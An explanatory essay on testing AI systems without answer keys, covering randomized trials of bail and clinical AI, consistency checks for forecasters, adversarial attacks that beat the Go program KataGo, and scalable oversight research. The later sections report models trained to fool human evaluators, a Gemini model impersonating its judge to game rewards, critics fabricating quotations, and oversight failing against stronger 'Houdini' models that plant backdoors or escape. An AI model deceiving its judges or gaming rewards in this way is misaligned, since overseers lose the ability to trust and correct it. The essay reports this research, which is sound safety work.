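Courts were already using risk scores by then, but most were much simpler than Kleinberg's algorithm. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a common American tool, adds up points for a defendant's age and criminal history. Such tools are only moderately accurate. When scoring a random person who goes on to fail and a random person who doesn't, a tool should give the first a higher score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that six tools courts use before trial do this 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

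The effects in practice have been much smaller than the 2018 simulations suggested were possible. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a sentencing tool that Virginia introduced in 2003. Judges changed their sentencing in response to the tool but often departed from its recommendations, and Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. Defendants' age, marital status and employment predicted the departures, which suggests that judges had other aims. Race also predicted them, with longer sentences for Black defendants, so the unmeasured aims were not necessarily all good.

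Some judges have useful information that the algorithm lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe Angelova and colleagues' study of 62 bail judges, a minority of whom outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances, while the unsuccessful judges jailed people for having an address in another state, which hardly predicts misconduct.

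Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 observational studies and found somewhat less jailing and reoffending where courts used risk tools, but they rated more than half of the studies at serious risk of bias. A court that adopts a risk score may change other things in the same year, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the score from the effects of those other changes.

### What randomisation adds

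In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random which cases get the AI's help. The two groups should then be alike on average, including in ways nobody recorded, so a later difference between them must come from the AI or from luck.

A trial also solves the problem of missing outcomes, at least for comparing judges who see the AI's score with judges who don't. Suppose each group has 100 defendants, and an unknown number N in each would behave well if released. Both groups of judges release 70 people, of whom 56 behave well in the group without the score and 59 in the group with it. The judges therefore needlessly hold N − 56 people in the first group and N − 59 in the second. The difference is 3 whatever N is, so the score has saved 3 people from needless detention.

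In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) applied this reasoning to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In 1,891 cases, a judge chose between cash bail and release on a signed promise to return. The researchers randomised whether the judge saw the PSA's recommendation. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 24% when the judge had, so the recommendation had some influence. But it did not significantly improve the judge's decisions on any of the researchers' measures. These are interim results from one county, covering about 40% of the trial's cases.

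Kleinberg and colleagues tested a more sophisticated algorithm and simulated what would happen if courts followed it, so this result doesn't refute theirs. But it shows that the simulated gain from one algorithm can't be used to predict what judges will achieve when they receive a different one as advice.

### Patients in Kenya

Medical trials can measure what patients care about. Earlier studies comparing AI with doctors mostly scored diagnoses and plans. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, counted how many patients did badly afterwards. Their trial, published in Nature Medicine in June, took place in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The staff were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and treat most patients without a doctor.

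The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with a tool called AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The tool, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, read what the clinician typed into the medical record and responded with suggestions and a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians could ignore the tool.

The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned them 3 and 14 days after their visits. A panel of physicians who didn't know which patients had been in the AI group then decided which cases were treatment failures, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an emergency referral or a missed diagnosis. There were 102 failures among 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 among 4,654 in the other group (2.0%).

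The AI group did slightly worse on these raw figures, with odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) 1.08 times as high as without AI. But after adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.77, which favours AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, which includes 1, the value for no effect.

The two ratios can point in opposite directions because the researchers randomised clinicians, not patients. They did this because a clinician who learns something from the tool with one patient can't forget it for the next. But with only 103 clinicians, chance can distribute the two groups unevenly across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw clinicians with AI and 401 saw clinicians without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the figures were 90 and 585.

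An invented example with two clinics shows how this could reverse the result.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

AI does better in each clinic but worse overall because most of its patients come from the clinic where more patients fail anyway. Comparing patients within the same clinic removes this distortion. The article doesn't give raw failure counts for each clinic, so it is unclear how much of the shift from 1.08 to 0.77 comes from differences between clinics and how much from differences between clinicians.

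The adjusted ratio is the better guide to the tool's effect, but it is still imprecise. It corresponds to about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are far from 14 independent confirmations because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them.

Agweyu and colleagues write that AI help "did not reduce treatment failure", which is too strong. They designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. The adjusted ratio suggests a smaller fall, from 2% to about 1.55%. With the researchers' own allowance for patients who share a clinician, a trial would need roughly 40,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size. Their other conclusion, that any benefit is probably modest, fits the data better.

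### Better decisions without better outcomes

Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits gave higher ratings to the clinicians who had AI. The odds of a higher rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan, and chance is very unlikely to explain either result. Decisions seemed to improve, but patients' outcomes didn't detectably change.

Part of the explanation is that most patients in primary care get better anyway. About 98 in 100 had no treatment failure even without AI, so there was often no failure for a better plan to prevent. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, makes a similar point about conditions that clear up by themselves. Deaths and hospital admissions are even rarer, and the university says detecting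 a modest effect on them could require more than 100,000 patients.

The experts were also rating what clinicians wrote in the record, and the tool let clinicians copy its suggestions into their notes, so the written plans could improve more than the care itself. Among the feverish patients whose prescriptions the researchers examined, 76% in the AI group received antibiotics, compared with 79% in the other group. Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in correct antibiotic use, or in how often clinicians started treatment for high blood pressure.

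Clinicians often didn't follow the advice either. In a review of 1,000 red alerts, they fully followed it 19.5% of the time and partly followed it 57.3% of the time. The experts considered the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of these cases, but thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28%. This suggests that patients might have benefited if clinicians had followed the advice more often. But the experts were again judging an option nobody took. They also rated 4% of the advice as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

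The trial found no sign that the tool harmed patients. Seventeen people died or went to hospital in the group without AI, and 14 in the group with it. These numbers are far too small to rule out rare harms, as Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Breast cancer screening has a version of the selective labels problem. Doctors take tissue samples only from women whose scans look suspicious, so at first nobody knows how many cancers they missed. Doctors diagnose many of the missed cancers before the next screening, and these are called "interval cancers".

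*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomised about 106,000 women. In the standard group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, an AI system sent some scans to one radiologist and some to two, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

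Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got the all-clear, so the extra detection did not come from calling back more healthy women. AI also reduced the radiologists' workload.

There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or roughly 82 cases against 93. The medical news site ecancer reported this as a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to show that AI didn't raise the rate by more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that standard.

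The interval cancers matter because a higher detection rate doesn't always help patients. Suppose screening finds 300 cancers and another 100 appear before the next round, a detection rate of 75%. If a new method finds 100 additional cancers that grow too slowly ever to cause harm, the rate rises to 400 out of 500, or 80%, but no patient benefits. Such cancers probably don't account for all the extra detections in Sweden, since detection improved for invasive cancers but not for the earliest, non-invasive kind. There were also fewer large tumours among the interval cancers, 38 compared with 48. Still, the trial has not shown that fewer women die.

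### If the AI decided alone

Neither medical trial included a group of patients for whom AI alone made the decisions. In Sweden, at least one radiologist read every scan, so the results support replacing the second reader in some cases but don't show what would happen without the first. In Kenya, the AI depended on clinicians to examine patients and type up what they found. AI alone might have done better than clinicians with AI if clinicians rejected good advice, or worse if they caught its mistakes, and neither trial could show which.

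Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a trial can provide some evidence about an AI deciding alone. When the judge and the PSA agree, they are equally right or wrong. When the judge released someone for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, the outcome shows who was right. The difficult cases are those where the judge set cash bail but the PSA recommended release. These made up 89 of the 943 cases in the group without PSA advice. The PSA does best if all of these people would have behaved well if released, and worst if none would have. The same reasoning gives the range of 6 to 21 failures for the algorithm with 100 defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range further by using both groups in the trial.

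By this method, the PSA alone would have imposed cash bail needlessly more often than the judge did. So would Llama 3, a 2024 language model given the same facts about each defendant, though this is weak evidence about current models or models with access to more of the case. The comparison also depends on how bad each kind of error is. For missed court dates, the judge is clearly better than the PSA only if a needless cash bail counts at least 1.63 times as much as wrongly releasing someone without it. Below that, the data don't show which is better. A trial can't determine what the weight should be.

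Such ranges are narrow only when people and AI mostly agree. The Kenyan clinicians fully followed fewer than a fifth of the red alerts that experts reviewed, and medicine has more than two options, each with its own unknown outcome. To find out how patients would fare under AI alone, researchers would need a trial in which its recommendations sometimes took effect without a clinician's approval. Screening might be the easiest place to try this, with AI clearing only the scans it rates as least suspicious, because two years of follow-up would reveal many of the cancers it missed. By then, some of the women with missed cancers would have lost time they needed for treatment.

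## Testing for contradictions and hidden weaknesses when there is no answer key

People can compare a system's answers with one another straight away, even when the outcomes will take years to arrive or never will. If a system gives a football team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but a 40% chance of getting past the group stage, a person who knows nothing about football can see that at least one of those numbers is wrong.

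Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this idea into a general test in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The tester picks questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even though nobody knows the answers. The system answers each question separately, and the tester checks whether its answers are related in that way. If they aren't, at least one answer is wrong, but the test doesn't show which.

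### Chess positions

Chess programs suit this kind of test because they play far better than the people who would otherwise grade them. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The rules of chess imply that some ratings must match. If White and Black trade places, the player to move should get the same rating as before. Rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change the rating if there are no pawns and no castling. When a player has only one legal move, making it can't change who is winning, and playing the move the program recommends shouldn't change the rating much either.

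The violation measure is the gap between the ratings.

| Check | Positions | Gap above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move played | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move played | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The first row looks worst partly because it records the largest gap across seven altered copies of each board, while the other checks compare a single pair. Still, about 180 boards had gaps above 0.5, a quarter of the scale. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. Once the rook had moved, Leela gave Black a 0% chance, because White could now force checkmate.

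Some of these contradictions come from limited thinking time. When Leela searched eight times as many positions, failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) repeated another team's similar tests on the program Stockfish and concluded that they are "not yet an effective technique" for finding its faults. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Martin's team found Stockfish much more consistent when it searched more deeply. A small gap between two quick estimates is therefore a minor fault compared with recommending a move that loses at once.

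### Forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues also tested the language models GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on forecasts. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 1, and the violation is how far their sum is from 1. If a model gives a 70% chance that women will hold over half the seats in the US Senate in 2035 and a 50% chance that they won't, the violation is 0.2. GPT-4 exceeded 0.2 on 10.9% of such pairs and on 12.5% of questions the researchers had reworded. GPT-3.5-turbo exceeded it on 52.6% of the pairs and 30.8% of the reworded questions.

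GPT-4 seemed to do much worse on Bayes' rule, with violations above 0.2 in 58.8% of cases. The rule requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A), since both are the chance that A and B happen together. For this check, Fluri and colleagues used the square root of the gap between the two products as the violation, so a gap of 4 percentage points was enough to reach 0.2, compared with 20 for negation. This stricter threshold may explain much of the difference, which they take as a sign that more complex checks could keep exposing errors as models improve.

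Their third area was law, where the truth often can't be observed, as with the jailed defendants in the previous section. For each of 1,560 real defendants, the researchers invented ten others with clearly better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), GPT-3.5-turbo denied the real defendant bail but would have granted it if the record had been worse. Another model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. When the researchers reworded the fact it weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions changed to "violation".

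The bail test reveals some bad decisions without anyone knowing what the defendants would have done. It can't show that the other 95% of the decisions are good, because a rule that jails everyone with a previous conviction would be completely consistent and would also pass.

### A bet that can't lose

Suppose a forecaster has to buy or sell tickets at prices set by the probabilities they state. If they give an event a 40% chance, a ticket that pays $100 if it happens costs $40. In a real example from *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), a model gave a 40.00% chance to a small fall in a share's price on one day, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to one or the other. The last figure should be 78.33%, the sum of the first two.

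A bettor can buy the first two tickets for $78.33, sell the third for $81.67, and keep the difference.

| What the share does | Bettor collects | Bettor pays out | Final profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fall | $100 | $100 | $3.34 |
| Small rise | $100 | $100 | $3.34 |
| Anything else | $0 | $0 | $3.34 |

A set of bets that guarantees a profit like this is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a forecaster is safe from Dutch books exactly when all their probabilities are consistent with a single probability distribution.

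*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats a Dutch book as a yes-or-no result, because a bettor can double the profit by doubling the stakes. Andrews and Sarkar limit the total stake to 1, which lets them compare models. Their measure is the largest value that

min over outcomes of Σ bᵢ(oᵢ − pᵢ)

can take when Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1. Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, oᵢ is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and bᵢ is the stake, which is negative for a ticket the bettor sells. In the example, each stake is a third, so the profit is 0.0334/3, or about 0.011. The measure also equals the smallest adjustment that removes the contradiction, where the size of an adjustment is the most that any one probability has to move. Raising the first two figures by 1.1 points and lowering the third by 1.1 makes them fit.

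Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. GPT-OSS-120B was the most consistent, with an average profit of 0.002, and Mistral Small 3.2 was the least consistent, with 0.199. An average adjustment of 0.2 percentage points wouldn't matter to most users, but an adjustment of 20 points would make the forecasts useless for many purposes.

Even GPT-OSS-120B became much less consistent when the researchers added irrelevant remarks. Mentioning that the user's phone battery was at 70% had a significant effect, and the worst remarks raised the profit about tenfold. Asking all 14 related questions at once removed nearly all the contradictions, but consistency alone doesn't make the model's numbers more accurate.

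The training text may be one source of contradictions. Suppose half the authors in it assert a claim and half deny it, and each side writes in its own style 80% of the time and in the other side's style the rest. A model that imitates them perfectly will give the claim an 80% chance when a question is in the asserting side's style, and 20% when it is in the denying side's. Dragonevskiy (2026) proves in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that more data and larger models don't remove this problem.

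### Does consistency predict accuracy?

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied ten checks to forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then compared the results with the forecasters' Brier scores, which measure accuracy. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, with overall correlations between 0.49 and 0.85 depending on the questions and the measure. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam correlated less strongly with the same scores, at 0.38 and 0.55, so consistency seems to be a somewhat better guide to forecasting accuracy than general ability.

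The checks varied widely in how well they correlated with accuracy. One of the best required P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(A and B), and its correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.92. The negation check had a correlation of 0.67 on one set of questions and −0.36 on another. All of these figures are imprecise because the comparison included so few forecasters.

Newer studies agree that more consistent models tend to be more accurate. Across Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.91, although some models may have seen the share prices in training. Hu and colleagues tested six language models on chess positions. With rotated boards excluded, the models ranked the same by consistency as by accuracy, except that the top two swapped places.

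All six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, failed the rotated-board test. They rated at most 10.6% of pairs within three pawns of each other, and they often rejected legal positions, usually because they counted kings that weren't there. Five of the six ran without step-by-step reasoning, so these results may be weak evidence of what current models can do.

These correlations can help someone choose between two forecasters, but not decide whether to believe a particular forecast, because a system can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation check, and so does one who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%.

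### Training a system to pass

Removing a contradiction does guarantee some improvement. Suppose a forecaster gives an event 50% and its negation 60%. Changing these to 45% and 55% cuts the total squared error from 0.61 to 0.605 if the event happens, and from 0.41 to 0.405 if it doesn't. Dragonevskiy shows that a suitable correction always reduces this error, whether or not the event happens.

But the gain is small when the contradiction is small, and it applies only to the two forecasts together. If the event happens, the forecaster would have done better on the first question by staying at 50%. This may help explain why, when Paleka and colleagues automatically corrected GPT-4o-mini's forecasts, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the correction but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. Similarly, when Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider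 the opposite of each question, its negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

Dragonevskiy trained small models against a bettor looking for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a profit whatever happens. The training cut the bettor's profit from contradictions between a statement and its negation by a factor of about 100, but in half the runs the models ended up giving uninformative answers. Adding a reward for calibration prevented this.

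In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model on real outcomes rather than for consistency. It became more accurate, and more consistent on most checks, though not on negation. The size of the consistency gain is unclear, because the main text gives 44% on the betting measure and the appendix gives 15%. Consistency is better evidence when it comes from training for accuracy, because a model trained directly for consistency can learn to game the score.

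Paleka and colleagues suggest extending the checks to decisions. If an AI ranks pension reform A above B, B above C, and C above A, a minister can tell that something is wrong without knowing which reform is best. The check can't show whether a consistent ranking is right.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

Random testing finds rare mistakes slowly. Fluri and colleagues also ran a search that repeatedly modified the chess positions with the largest contradictions to produce larger contradictions. The search raised the share of rotated or reflected boards with a gap above 0.5 from 0.05% to between 0.2% and 0.5%.

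In Go, the result of the game shows whether an attack worked, so a program can learn to attack by playing. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They could run KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't see its internal values. Their first attacker tricked KataGo into ending games too early, but this worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all. They blocked that trick with a simple rule, and a second attacker then found a more effective one.

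An attacking program lures the Go program KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when it examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Even at 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

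The attacker beats KataGo at Go but loses to amateurs whom KataGo beats. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle, because they give each player a single number.

People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on Wang's team, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

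### The defences

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a newer version that was searching only lightly. After more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same version when that version searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a later version of this defence and two others by training new attackers against each one. The attackers still won often, even when the defended systems examined 65,536 positions per move.

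| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo's training on ring positions, as of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against ever newer attackers | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network (a vision transformer) | 78% |

All three attackers used variants of the ring, which human players find easy to counter. Another attacker found a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

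The defences did make attacks harder. Each round of training taught KataGo to beat the attackers it had already faced. One new attacker won 81% of games against the version trained for nine rounds when that version examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

### From beating everyone to being reliable everywhere

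A win rate is an average over the positions that a program's opponents create. If KataGo won 1,000 ordinary games in a row, its true rate of losing such games would probably be below about 0.3%. That figure would not measure how often KataGo loses to an opponent who steers every game towards the same blind spot. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before.

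The symmetry checks might not have found it either. If KataGo misjudges a ring, it will probably misjudge the mirror image in the same way, so the two ratings would agree even though both are wrong. Comparing its ratings from one move to the next would expose the sudden drop from near-certain victory, but only in a game where someone had formed a ring.

The Go results don't show how often a system will give bad answers to people who aren't trying to defeat it, although unusual cases can also arise by accident. The results matter more where somebody gains from the system's mistakes. If a bank lets an AI approve loans, some applicants will look for whatever gets a loan approved, and they can share what works. The AI's record with earlier applicants won't show how well it performs with these.

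## Checking a stronger system with the help of other AI

Developers train many AI systems by rewarding answers that people approve of, so a system can learn to produce whatever its judges accept. This training works as long as the judges can tell good answers from bad ones. When the system knows more than they do, they need another way to find its mistakes, and most proposals use other AI systems to help them.

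### Training on approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the first model to get high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this training affects the people who check the answers.

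On one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes and a copy of the story to decide which answer was correct. On the other task, the model wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The models' true accuracy barely changed with training, but evaluators approved more of their answers.

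| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, and their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' tests.

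In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the story task. The software cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model that graded the answers never saw the story at all. Under these conditions, the model could improve its score only by becoming more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was gaming the score.

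They did this only for the general reward model and did not repeat the human part of the study. The programming task had milder faults. So the original experiment shows that training can produce answers that fool people, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary training does so. Chandna and colleagues accept the general danger and say it has already occurred in commercial systems trained on users' feedback.

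A cleaner demonstration from Google DeepMind uses an AI judge in place of people. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker Gemini model accepted its answer. They used the true answers only to measure accuracy. The reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the model's solutions included commentary that impersonated the judge or another participant.

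### How debate is supposed to work

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to check stronger systems. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers to a question, replying to each other for a fixed number of rounds. A weaker judge, either a person or another AI, then picks the winner, and in training the winner gets the reward.

The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, because a liar has to defend a whole argument and the opponent needs to find only one fault in it. Suppose two systems disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps, which is too long for the judge to repeat. Each system states the value it has after step 512. If the values match, the disagreement arises in the second half; otherwise, it arises in the first. Halving the disputed part ten times leaves a single step, which the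 judge can check.

Theorists have proved that some forms of debate give the honest side an advantage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a design by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in which the honest side needs only a manageable amount of computing, and the dishonest side gains nothing from having exponentially more. But the judge still has to rule correctly on the small question left at the end, and a judge with a systematic bias could let the dishonest side win. Many real arguments also don't divide neatly into small questions, and a debater may offer one that is persuasive but too complicated for the judge to evaluate.

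### Whether debate makes judges more accurate

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three earlier studies in which judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. This form of consultancy is a rather weak baseline, since a consultant free to choose its answer would be right more often.

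Some of the clearest early gains from debate came when the debaters could quote evidence from a text hidden from the judge. When the judge could see everything, the advantage shrank, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge statements about little-known scientific and technological topics. About half held a false general belief about their topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns each of up to 100 words. In the main group, 41.3% chose the right statement before the debate and 57.6% did afterwards. In the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

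The 16-point rise probably overstates the benefit, because the main group happened to start below chance. If everyone in it had ignored the debate and guessed at random, its expected accuracy would have risen to 50%. Two other groups also read debates before discussing them, and combining all three gives a fairer estimate. Judging by the percentages, they had 324 people in total, whose accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, so they were still wrong about four times in ten.

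Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing.

Having strong systems argue may not be the best way to use them. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a cooperative method of settling disagreements beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions. Debate worked better with the stronger judges, although it is meant to help weak ones.

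### AI critics

In a simpler arrangement, one system answers, another says whether it agrees and why, and a judge decides. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI critics helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, though the critics sometimes invented flaws. Larger models were better critics, but their answers were harder to criticise.

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models on programming problems and logic puzzles. In three pairs, the weaker model judged answers more accurately with a critic than without one, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. Most of the improvement came from accepting fewer wrong answers. The other two pairs showed no benefit. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

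The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests a simple test to run before relying on a critic. A developer can give the critic and the judge the same set of answers and see which marks them more accurately.

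Kenton and colleagues used a critic during training. One model learned both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and if six votes accepted it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters more than the two-point gain because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

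The critic learned to fool the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it won on almost every problem by writing at length. Against a weaker judge, it made up quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Limiting critiques to 150 words kept the main experiment balanced but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. The researchers could measure the damage because they had the true answers, which developers won't have for the questions where they most need a critic.

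### Learning from a weaker teacher

In 2023, Burns and colleagues tried a different approach called weak-to-strong training. A weaker model labels examples, and a stronger model trains on those labels. Their experiments showed that weak supervision can bring out abilities in the stronger model.

A strong model trained on a weak model's labels can outperform the weak model if the weak model's mistakes follow no pattern. Suppose the weak model mislabels 100 of 1,000 film reviews at random. No simple rule predicts which ones, so a strong model that already understands reviews will probably learn the difference between praise and complaint, and get most of the 100 right. The model that imitated bail judges and outperformed them may have benefited in the same way. But if the weak model misreads every sarcastic review, its mistakes follow a rule, and the strong model may learn that rule too.

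This is a way to train a system, but someone who wants to check whether the student's latest answer is right still needs another method.

### When the gap widens

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied how well one model can supervise another, depending on the gap in their abilities. It used four games in which a "Houdini" model tries to defeat a supervising "Guard" model. In Mafia, the Guards look for a hidden killer among the players. In Debate, the Guard judges which side is right. In Backdoor Code, it inspects programs for deliberately hidden faults, and in Wargames, it tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company.

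Each model had a general Elo rating and separate ratings for playing Guard and Houdini. The researchers fitted lines to show how skill in each role rose with general ability, then estimated how often supervision would succeed against a Houdini whose general rating was 400 points above the Guard's. In chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to win about 9% of the points.

| Game | Estimated success with a 400-point gap |
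|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate had by far the highest success rate, at 51.7%, but that is hardly better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Success rates generally fell further as the gap grew.

These estimates already assume the best number of steps in a chain of supervision, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then helps check an even stronger one. Each step is easier than having the trusted model check the strongest one directly, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps succeeds 80% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 51% of the time.

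In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, they improved more as Houdinis than as Guards, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. The working backdoors were no harder to detect. These differences between games are more informative than the exact percentages, because Engels and colleagues told the models to play these roles, used simple backdoors, and treated the steps in a chain as independent.

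### People as referees

Another way to help a weaker judge is to ask smaller questions. A person who couldn't check a 50-page proof may be able to check whether one step follows from the one before. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematics benchmark built around this idea.

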